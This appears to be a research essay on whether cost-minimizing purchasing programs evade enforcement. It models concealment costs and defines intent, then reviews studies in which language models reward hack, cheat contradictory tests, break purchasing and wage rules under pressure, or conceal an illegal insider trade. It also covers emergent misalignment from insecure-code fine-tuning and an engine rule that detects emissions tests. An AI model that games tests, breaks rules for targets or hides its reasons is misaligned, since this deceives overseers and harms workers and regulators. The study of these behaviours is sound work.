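A price reader has none of these. Its choice of supplier may change the chance of a seizure, but nothing in the program connects the two. The former labor inspector with orders to take the lowest quote understands enforcement but isn't trying to evade it. An enforcement modeler that can only return a supplier's name has few ways to act on its predictions, although it could still pick the lax plant whose goods pass through the port where seizure is least likely.

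A buyer needs the same four things to be deterred. If it switches to the strict supplier because customs officers are seizing goods, it also acts to lower its chance of being caught, but it does so by ending the breach, whereas an evader continues it. An enforcement modeler can therefore respond to a crackdown in either way, and if its only goal is to minimize cost, it will choose the cheaper one.

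### What concealment is worth

In the earlier example, the lax supplier charges 90, a replacement from the strict supplier costs 100, and a seizure chance of 20% raises the average cost of the lax choice to 110. Suppose the quieter port from the concealment test, again for an extra 2, cuts the chance of seizure to 5%:

90 + 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 97.

This is 13 less than the lax supplier costs without the quiet port, and 3 less than the strict supplier. An enforcement modeler told only to minimize expected cost would therefore pay the 2. A price reader never does, although not paying it costs the firm 13 per shipment. The savings would come only from replacement orders the firm no longer has to place, and the price reader doesn't connect those orders to the first one.

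The offer also changes how strict enforcement must be before obeying the law is the cheapest choice. Suppose the quiet port always cuts the chance of seizure to a quarter.

| Chance of seizure at the usual port | Lax supplier, usual port | Lax supplier, quiet port | Strict supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 110 | 97 | 100 |
| 40% | 130 | 102 | 100 |

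Concealment isn't worth the fee when the chance of seizure is below about 2.7%, and the strict supplier is cheapest when it is above 32%. The quiet port more than triples the share of lax shipments that officers must seize at the usual port to make a cost-minimizing modeler obey the law, from 10% to 32%.

The government could instead fine the firm whenever customs officers seize a concealed shipment. The expected cost would then be 97 + 0.05 × fine, so any fine above 60 would make the strict supplier cheaper. That would lead a modeler whose objective includes fines to switch suppliers, but it would have no effect on a price reader, which wasn't hiding anything and wouldn't count the fine.

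### Would it still choose the lax supplier?

Evasion depends on why the system acted, so a firm that wants to identify it needs a definition of intent that also applies to software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

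The formal version compares the agent's actual policy with an alternative it could have followed:

expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with certain outcomes held at the values they have under the actual policy.

If this holds, those outcomes are enough to explain why the agent didn't choose the alternative. The set of outcomes must also be minimal, which keeps irrelevant side effects from counting as intended. It can still contain several outcomes, because an agent may act for several reasons that would each be too weak alone.

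If the strict supplier matched the lax supplier's price of 90, the price reader would have no reason to keep choosing the lax supplier. By this definition, then, it intends to get the low price. If someone instead guaranteed that no inspector would visit the strict plant, but its quote stayed at 100, the price reader would still buy from the lax supplier, so it doesn't intend to buy from an uninspected plant.

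The answer changes if the tester lets the quote vary with enforcement. Suppose compliance costs account for the whole difference between 90 and 100, and the tester uses a causal model of the market in which weak enforcement lowers the price. Removing the inspectors from the strict plant now reduces its quote to 90, which makes it as good as the other plant. Weak enforcement then counts as an intended means to the low price. Ward and colleagues similarly conclude, correctly, that a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans.

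This conclusion is wrong for the price reader because it has no variable for enforcement. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem in their main definition by using the agent's own causal model. They also give a behavioral version for cases where nobody can see that model, which counts an outcome as intended if the agent changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. This version is reliable only if the tester and the agent share a causal model. The firm can reduce the risk of a mistake by holding the quotes fixed when it changes enforcement. The conclusion would be correct for an enforcement modeler that signs a three-year contract with the lax plant because it expects weak enforcement to keep the price down. That still isn't evasion, because the modeler relies on weak enforcement but does nothing to avoid detection.

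Paying the fee of 2 is different, because the modeler does it to avoid seizures. If shipments through the usual port were guaranteed to fare as well as those through the quiet port, the modeler would stop paying, since the lax choice would cost 95 without the fee and 97 with it. The same guarantee would not change the behavior of a proxy learner that chose the quiet port out of habit.

Ward and colleagues further limit intention to the cases in which the action changes the outcome. Suppose officers at the usual port would have let 80 of 100 shipments through, and officers at the quiet port seize 5 of the other 20. The modeler then intentionally gets only 15 shipments through, because the remaining 80 would have arrived anyway.

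They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Two of the four requirements for evasion, the available actions and the objective, follow from this. If the firm removed the cost of seizures from the objective, the modeler could still predict seizures but couldn't intend to avoid them.

The definition leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that someone foresees as almost certain. An enforcement modeler that buys from a plant without ventilation, and can predict that the workers will breathe solvent, doesn't intend this in Ward and colleagues' sense. The foam makers who knew about the damage to the ozone layer didn't intend it either. A court might still treat them more harshly than a buyer who could not have foreseen the damage.

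Language models are harder to test in this way. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it changed its answer once he had the knowledge. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognize what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a purchasing model that customs will not seize a shipment could have the same side effect, since it suggests that the shipment may be illegal.

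### Does the difference matter if the harm is the same?

One objection is that a ton of CFC-11 does the same damage whether the buyer was ignorant or hid the drums behind lumber. Workers at an unventilated solvent plant are no better off if the program that placed the order looked only at prices. If only results matter, a regulator has little reason to ask what the program represents.

This is right for any single purchase, but the results differ over repeated purchases. If a firm orders ten shipments from a place where the law is weakly enforced and officers seize 20% of shipments at random, the chance of losing at least one is 89%. If the firm uses the quiet port, the chance is 40%. Concealment can therefore keep a harmful practice going for longer. Understanding enforcement can also end the practice sooner, because a severe enough customs crackdown makes a firm that models enforcement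 switch suppliers, but not one that looks only at prices.

A stronger objection, from the security expert Bruce Schneier, is that an AI system may get around a rule without understanding that it has done so. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Tax loopholes are his main example. He argues that AI systems will find hacks in economic and political rules too, and that this requires no "evil intent on the part of anyone." Dark Reading's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* reports that he is most worried about AI systems doing this without people noticing.

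A hack in this sense follows the rules while defeating their purpose, so the foam makers, who broke a rule, don't strictly fit the definition. The price reader fits it better because it follows its instructions exactly, with a result that the person who wrote them presumably didn't want.

But Schneier also uses an example of outright cheating, in which Volkswagen engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. The engineers knew that this was cheating, but Schneier argues that an AI system asked to maximize performance and pass the test could arrive at the same design without knowing that it was cheating.

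Suppose a program designs engine software by trying out rules and scoring them. The software can turn the emissions control on or off and can sense whether the steering wheel is moving. The official test takes place on rollers, with the steering wheel still. A car that passes scores 100, or 90 if the control is on during normal driving, and a car that fails scores 0.

| Rule | Passes the test | Score |
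|---|---|---|
| Control always on | Yes | 90 |
| Control always off | No | 0 |
| On only when the wheel moves | No | 0 |
| On only when the wheel is still | Yes | 100 |

The program selects the last rule, which cheats. It has an action that affects the test result and a score that counts failure, but it doesn't need a representation of regulators or detection, only a steering signal that happens to differ between the test and the road. So a search can produce something that works just like evasion without meeting the first of the four requirements.

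The program can't adapt the trick without searching again. If regulators start turning the wheel during the test, the car fails. A system that represented the test as a test could look for another way to recognize it, or predict which changes to the procedure would expose the software.

### Options that nobody listed

The engine program could find the cheating rule because that rule was one of the four it tried. This suggests the main argument that the solvent buyer lacks something that evasion requires. A program that chooses among twenty quotes can only output one of those twenty, however long it runs, and none of them is a request to relabel the drums.

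That is true, but it is equally true of an enforcement modeler with the same list. The list protects the firm in both cases, so the argument supports limiting a program's outputs more than keeping it ignorant. If the list includes the quiet port at 92, the two programs behave differently, and the price reader's ignorance does prevent it from paying for concealment.

Even that protection fails if someone else has priced the risk of detection. Suppose an insurer covers seized shipments for a premium equal to the expected loss. The insured totals are 110 for the lax supplier through the usual port, 97 for the lax supplier through the quiet port, and 100 for the strict supplier. A price reader that compares these totals now picks the quiet port. It has in effect paid the 2, although only the insurer has estimated what customs officers do. Suppliers can also add hidden options. A drum labeled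 HCFC-141b may meet the written specification and be the cheapest on the list because it contains CFC-11.

A firm loses the protection of the list if it lets the program assemble its own options. If the program can combine any of 20 suppliers with 5 ports, 4 descriptions on the customs form and 3 shipment sizes, it has 1,200 combinations, and some may amount to concealment even though nobody designed them to. A program that tried them all and recorded the total cost, including replacements, could find these combinations blindly, as the engine program did.

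Testing every combination separately would take far too long in a real market. With the usual statistical standards, it takes about 75 shipments through each of two routes to tell a seizure chance of 20% from one of 5%. At that rate, testing 1,200 combinations would take 90,000 shipments, or more than 600 years at twelve a month. A program that assumed each port has the same effect whatever the goods or the paperwork could combine the data and compare the five ports with 375 shipments, or in about two and a half years. An enforcement modeler with access to published seizure figures could choose the weakly enforced port for its first order.

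Knowledge of enforcement therefore matters most where trials are slow or expensive. It matters less where a program can practice in a simulator, as engine software can. To build a customs simulator, someone would have to estimate how officers respond to routes and labels. A program that practiced in it could exploit those estimates without starting with any of its own.

A language model may not need to practice at all. Schneier expects that an AI system trained on a country's tax laws and court rulings would find loopholes that nobody has thought of. Descriptions of smuggling are also common in text, so a language model that handles purchasing could suggest a false customs description because its training text included one. Such a model may well have the representation of detection already. Once the firm lets it write customs forms and tells it to minimize total cost, including seizures,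 it meets the other three requirements.

A program that can't generate new options may still receive them from people. Suppose a price reader e-mails its suppliers to ask for a lower quote, and one offers to ship the solvent under a false label that avoids an inspection fee. The program will accept if that makes the quote the lowest, just as it would accept a discount for ordering in bulk.

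## Whether knowing that a shortcut is illicit changes how it generalizes

A purchasing agent built on a language model might accept a supplier's offer of a false label, just as a price reader might, but its training text almost certainly included court reports on customs fraud, handbooks for labor inspectors and news stories about bribes. It may also have inferred facts about enforcement that no document stated, as language models did with the unnamed cities. Whether such an agent uses this information is an open question.

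### Having knowledge and using it

A language model has a piece of knowledge if some prompt can make that knowledge affect its output. It uses the knowledge when its output would have been different without it. Suppose an agent receives twenty quotes in January, is told to pick the lowest, and does. In February someone adds a sentence saying that customs officers have started opening drums from the northern port, and the agent picks a different supplier. It needed what it already knew about customs to make sense of that sentence. An agent that could only compare prices would have repeated January's choice, so this agent has knowledge of customs even in the months when it simply picks the lowest quote.

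A small change in instructions can change what a model does with its knowledge. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents worked on tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions asked for code that followed the specification but also made acceptance depend on passing the tests, without saying which came first. Five models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. They rarely denied the contradiction in their reasoning, and one wrote, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." When the researchers added one sentence stating the priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. The original instructions were ambiguous, so the cheating wasn't plain disobedience. But ignorance of the conflict can't explain it either, because the models had recognized the conflict.

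Knowledge that an agent doesn't use today can also matter when a firm fine-tunes the agent by training it further on a small set of examples. Suppose those examples are the firm's old orders, most of which went to uninspected plants. The agent might only learn to favor such plants. But if it connects the orders with lawbreaking, it might learn something broader, such as that it is an agent that breaks rules, and then start to misdescribe goods on customs forms. Researchers have tested for this kind of generalization by keeping a behavior the same and changing what it means.

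### The same insecure code for two purposes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests. Each answer contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment", where a misaligned answer is one that is harmful or deceptive in ways that developers try to prevent. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

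Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the often-quoted 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to how often misalignment spreads, because they chose the eight questions for their interesting results.

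*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups that Betley and colleagues also trained. One was trained on secure code. The other, called "educational", was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users' messages asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational answers can be explained without assuming bad intent, unlike slipping a security hole into a stranger's program.

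The same design would work for the purchasing agent. A firm could train two copies on identical orders from uninspected plants. In one set of records, a manager simply asks for solvent. In the other, a labor inspectorate asks for the orders to trace how the plants operate. An agent that read only prices couldn't tell the two sets apart. If only the first copy later falsified customs forms, the difference would have come from what the orders meant, since the orders were the same.

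In 2026 Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that training on the educational control data could also produce misalignment. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on these data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. For GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation in the training data had partly confined the misaligned answers to prompts that resembled those data. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the note, so the original conclusion holds up better for that model.

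In the same paper, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about boredom on a fishing trip. A purchasing agent trained on a firm's honest orders and a few dishonest ones from one port could likewise pass a general test of good conduct and misbehave only when that port comes up.

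### How far the effect extends

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the insecure-code effect outside the largest models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used 240 prompts to compare models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They found the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and was still no more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

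Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the spread is an artifact of too much training. Their results show that a model can learn the narrow habit without the spread, but not whether the meaning of the code matters, because they didn't include the educational data. The link with size would make sense if larger models have a richer concept of wrongdoing for training to act on, but larger models also differ in many other ways.

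Nadaf looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before it was trained to misbehave. He had the model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing them as cautious. The differences between the resulting activations were similar in four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model already had a general way of representing what kind of person is speaking. Nadaf then removed this pattern from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise led to 27.7% misaligned answers. The rate fell to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the original pattern to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

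This supports the idea that fine-tuning can draw on something the model already had, but it is weaker evidence that the narrow habit and its spread have separate causes, because Nadaf's removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow habit, so there was nothing to spread. His comparison of insecure and educational code is also mixed. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers than the first step on educational code did, but an ordinary chat data set pushed it further than either. After training, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. All of this comes from one model at a size where the effect is weak.

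*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against treating models like people. It proposes explaining the spread by how similar the training data and the test questions are in the model's own representations, rather than by concepts or personas. The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. If a model represents insecure code and bad medical advice as similar because both are harmful, then a measure of similarity would detect what others call a concept of wrongdoing.

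### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The insecure-code models imitated examples that researchers had written. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied models that instead learned reward hacking through trial and error in the company's own coding tasks. Reward hacking means earning a training reward by exploiting a flaw in how the trainers measure success. For example, a program that exits before the tests run can make a faulty checker report that it passed. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned such tricks went on to pretend to share their trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research.

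MacDiarmid and colleagues then ran the training with a system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated on the coding tasks, but they no longer generalized from cheating to other misconduct. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the educational control, because in both cases the behavior stays the same but the prompt presents it as legitimate.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by cheating, and ran the training five times for each condition. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. When trained without a permissive prompt, these models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment that included scenarios where a model could blackmail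 someone or frame a colleague. When the training prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

They also tried to give the model the same view in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as articles explaining that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses, and then ran the coding tasks without the permissive prompt. The model defended reward hacking in questions, debates and reviews of its own work. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without the documents. It had apparently acquired the belief in the sense that it could state and defend it, but the belief didn't determine what it learned from cheating.

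Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents to test whether such documents can influence later learning at all. These linked reward hackers with consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes make an act right. After the same coding tasks, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. They infer that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override the one between cheating and general bad behavior, which presumably came from the model's original training. They tested only one model and used far less text than its original training did, so a larger set of documents might override that association. If the firm's purchasing agent calmly explains why an unusual order is legitimate, that is little evidence of what the agent would learn from placing many such orders.

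The UK AI Security Institute obtained much weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. When the prompt included hints about the tricks, all four learned to cheat in most settings. But the worst runs had overall misalignment scores of only 4.0% to 6.4%, and the largest model hardly changed. When the Olmo models had learned about the tricks from documents instead, their scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One run reached 65% in the scenario about framing a colleague, but 2.5% to 5.5% in the other tests listed.

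The prompts with hints had told the models not to use the tricks. If a sense of doing something forbidden were enough to spread misconduct, misconduct should have clearly spread in these runs, and mostly it didn't. Inoculation gave no clear benefit either. A reader of the post by Golechha, Black and Bloom noticed that a prompt asking the model to "please hack" had led to the most misalignment on average, contrary to Anthropic's result. The reply was that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

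Another possible explanation for why permission works is that the model ties its cheating to the wording of the prompt, and so behaves well when that wording is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. After training on another model's answers, even a prompt that asked for right answers brought some misalignment back. That shouldn't have happened if only the meaning of the permission mattered. Permission therefore seems to work partly through its meaning and partly as a cue, but the experiments so far don't establish the proportions. The educational data are less open to this objection, because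 the users' requests varied in wording.

### Systems that never had the concept

The experiments make it plausible that a concept of wrongdoing can cause a narrow habit to spread to other conduct, at least in some large models. If a purchasing agent learns from purchases that it associates with breaking the law, its makers should check how it fills in forms and answers auditors, as well as where it buys.

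But every model in these experiments had already been trained on a large part of what people have written about crime, deceit and punishment. None of the studies taught the same insecure code or tricks to a model without this background, so they can't show how a habit would generalize in a system that lacks the concept of an illicit shortcut. The question hardly applies to a price reader, which learns nothing from its orders.

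A proxy learner could still carry a habit into new areas. If it learned from solvent orders that thin paperwork goes with low prices, it might rank trucking firms with thin paperwork first when asked to arrange transport. The paperwork would be what connects the two tasks, so we would expect no change in tasks where paperwork plays no part, though an auditor might mistake the habit for spreading misconduct. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave bad medical advice, which shares no obvious surface feature with insecure code.

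### A purchasing agent with a rule in its instructions

Most companies will use a language model as it comes and write the relevant rules into its instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models this way. Each model worked as a purchasing assistant in a company chat, was told to keep costs low and deliveries fast, and had to order toner from one of five vendors. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800. The two vendors certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, charged $5,200 and $5,800 and delivered more slowly. In some runs, the instructions said that state regulation required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The researchers ran each request 25 times.

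When the rule was binding and the instructions did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time. The table shows how five of them responded when the instructions changed, with a price reader added for comparison.

| Share of orders from a certified vendor | Binding rule, no fine mentioned | Binding rule, $2,400 fine, audit unlikely | Instructions only mention that a regulation exists |
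|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |
| Price reader | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash is the most instructive case. Certification adds $2,400 to the cheapest order, so breaking the rule is cheaper on average when the fine is also $2,400 and unlikely to be imposed. Gemini usually broke it under those conditions. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, obeying is cheaper on average if the chance of a fine is above one in three, and Gemini returned to 100% compliance. It thus responded to enforcement while every quote stayed the same, which the working standard requires and no price reader can do. But it wasn't a pure cost minimizer, since it also obeyed when no penalty was mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to economists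 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of day care centers, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. The parents apparently took the fine as a price for being late.

Across all combinations of wording and fines, the models chose certified vendors between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. These figures aren't rates of lawful behavior, because they include runs in which the instructions said certification was "not mandatory" and choosing an uncertified vendor broke no rule. The runs with a binding rule are better evidence of lawful behavior.

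An employee's urgent deadline also reduced the share of certified orders. In runs that mentioned the regulation and a small fine, it reduced the share to 9% or less in every model. Some models were already close to that, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from at least 84% to 9%. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what users ask returned only Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%.

In 96% of the 6,743 orders that Okamoto and colleagues classed as violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. Often the agent acknowledged the rule and then explained why cost or time should take priority. Agents that had chosen an uncertified vendor also frequently corrected themselves when a user asked them to double-check. The request contained no new information about the rule, so these agents already had what they needed to comply.

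### When the target can't be met legally

A manager can also pressure an agent without mentioning any exception to the rules. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models set wages over 30 periods. The labor cost target tightened every ten periods, and in the last ten it was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. No model paid less than the minimum in matched runs where the target stayed at its first level, but five of the eight did under the strictest target. Qwen3-Max paid an illegal wage in all of the last ten periods, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 70%, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about 67% each, and o3-mini in 47%. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did.

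Because the matched runs differed only in the target, the target must have caused the violations. But a model that obeyed the wage law didn't necessarily obey other rules. In a similar test with an investment portfolio, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded a limit on risky holdings in 90% to 100% of periods once they could no longer reach the target without doing so.

Another result about the portfolio limit illustrates the difference between having knowledge and using it. When a user openly asked for a trade above the limit, all eight models refused every time. When they had only a return target and nobody asked them to break the limit, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two more did so in over 30%. Evidently the models could recognize a breach when a user named it. Perhaps they had learned to refuse certain kinds of requests and didn't apply the same check to their own plans.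 This case was extreme, though, and across all the tests Ling and colleagues ran, six of the eight models broke rules more often when a user asked them to.

A plain instruction to earn money doesn't always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation where models run competing coffee roasters, agents told only to maximize net income never traded with their rival or sent it a message, so they didn't collude.

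A model's reasoning can also reflect what it recognizes less reliably under pressure. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose which memes to publish, and a threat to their economic survival raised the share of harmful choices by 14.83 percentage points on average. The most advanced models also named the harm in their reasoning much less often. *MemeEconomy* attributes the change to motive rather than misunderstanding, arguing that the agents mostly understood the event and the audience. But scores on its two measures of understanding ranged from 50% to 83% and from 46% to 61%, so the agents may often have misunderstood.

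Breaking a rule openly is different from deliberately evading it, as the foam makers did when they hid what they bought. Most of the purchasing agents hid nothing from their colleagues, although a regulator who saw only the orders would have seen no explanation. The exceptions are hard to predict from how often a model complies. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the most compliant of the twelve models, but they had the highest shares of violations that didn't mention the regulation, 7.4% and 6.6%. Okamoto and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and concealed the reason in its report. Strongly worded prohibitions made this less frequent but didn't stop it.

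## Changing the system and what each change reveals to it

A rule in a purchasing agent's instructions helps only if the program can read it, and some agents in the toner experiment read the rule and still put cost first. The solvent firm can instead screen suppliers before the program sees them, add a charge for weak enforcement to each quote, give the program enforcement scores and a constraint, or penalize it afterward for bad choices. Some of these changes also teach the program about enforcement, which matters if the firm valued the program's ignorance for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave.

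### When a program gains from knowing

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a variable can matter to a decision. It has value of information if a decision-maker could do better by learning it before deciding. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects grades, so the best predictor reacts to race. But once the predictor has the school, adding race would not improve its predictions.

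Similarly, the price reader reacts to enforcement through the quotes, but knowing the inspectors' calendar wouldn't help it, because its objective counts only the quote. Screening and the charge don't change this. A constraint on enforcement scores, or a penalty that depends on enforcement, makes information about enforcement useful to it. The analysis assumes optimal decisions and a known causal structure, and it can't show how strong an incentive is.

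### Screening suppliers first

Suppose the firm rejects every supplier that operates under below-average enforcement, which leaves about ten of the twenty. In the earlier price model, the cheapest of those ten operates under enforcement about 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.8 for an approved supplier picked at random. The program still favors weaker enforcement, but it can't go below the cutoff. The average price rises from about 81 to about 91, partly because the screen also removes suppliers that were cheap for reasons other than weak enforcement.

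Screening suppliers reveals almost nothing to a program that only reads prices, because its input is just a shorter list. A program that learns from past orders could infer more. If it still has last year's full list, it can identify the suppliers that failed the screening from the missing names, and it could work out what they have in common.

Many of the available scores describe countries and types of goods rather than plants. The EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which bans products made with forced labor from the EU market from December 14, 2027, required the European Commission to publish a database of risky products and areas by June 14, 2026. The database was missing when the Commission launched the website meant to hold it, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026). For now, Mondaq's *Nytt EU-forbud kan stanse salg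 av produkter i Norge og EU* points companies to sources such as the Global Slavery Index and a US Labor Department list of 204 goods from 82 countries.

Country ratings also matter under the EU's deforestation rules, which apply from December 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Update August 2026* (2026). The *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation free products* (2026) has a section on simplified checks for goods from low-risk countries. A country rating would not help the solvent firm if all twenty plants were in one country, because they would all get the same score.

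To score individual plants, the firm needs information from them, and EU law may limit how much it can ask for. From July 2029, the EU's due diligence directive will require the largest companies to look for abuses among their suppliers. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* (2026), lawmakers have narrowed the directive to companies with a turnover of at least €1.5 billion (and, for EU companies, at least 5,000 employees) and added safeguards against disproportionate requests to smaller business partners. Small plants with little paperwork may be the suppliers the firm most needs to ask.

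An approved list doesn't protect the firm legally either. Mondaq's *A Practical Roadmap For Compliance With The EU Forced Labour Regulation* explains that the ban applies no matter how careful the company's checks were.

### How often audits mislead

Buyers often rely on social audits, in which private firms inspect a workplace for compliance with labor law or a buyer's own code. The advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights warns in *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) that new due diligence laws may entrench these audits despite evidence that they are inadequate. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* describes a Cornell University study of 40,458 factory audits, about 45% of which were unreliable. In China and India the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with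 wage laws than the reliable ones.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to improve environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than it costs to take the pollution readings. The researchers sent technicians to repeat the measurements unannounced and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low ones would attract more attention.

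For about half of the 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The research organization 3ie reports that the Gujarat regulator has responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

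Neither study measures how much advance notice alone distorts an audit, so the coached workers in Nigeria illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. But the Gujarat figures show how false reports can affect an approved list. If 50 of 100 plants pass because they meet the standard and another 29 pass falsely, 37% of the approved plants break the rules. Cutting false passes by 80% lowers that share to about 10%. A program that takes the lowest approved quote will probably buy from rule breakers more often than these shares suggest, because they have avoided the costs of compliance.

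### Adding a charge for weak enforcement

The firm can instead keep all twenty suppliers and correct their quotes. With E for the strength of enforcement and a charge of c for each standard deviation of weakness, the program sees

corrected price = price − cE = 100 + (6 − c)E + noise.

A supplier one standard deviation below average has c added to its quote, and a supplier one standard deviation above average has c subtracted. The adjustment is only on paper, so the firm still pays the original quote.

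| Charge | Remaining effect of enforcement | Correlation with corrected price | Average enforcement at the chosen supplier | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 0.60 | −1.12 | 81.3 |
| 4 | +2 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.0 |
| 8 | −2 | −0.24 | +0.45 | 88.2 |

A charge of 6 cancels the selection for weak enforcement and costs the firm 3.7 per order. A charge of 4 leaves 2 of the 6 points in place. The standard deviation of the corrected price is then √(2² + 8²) = 8.25, the correlation between corrected price and enforcement is 2/8.25 = 0.24, and the cheapest of twenty has enforcement 1.87 × 0.24 = 0.45 below average. A charge of 8 overcorrects, and the cheapest of twenty then has enforcement 0.45 above average.

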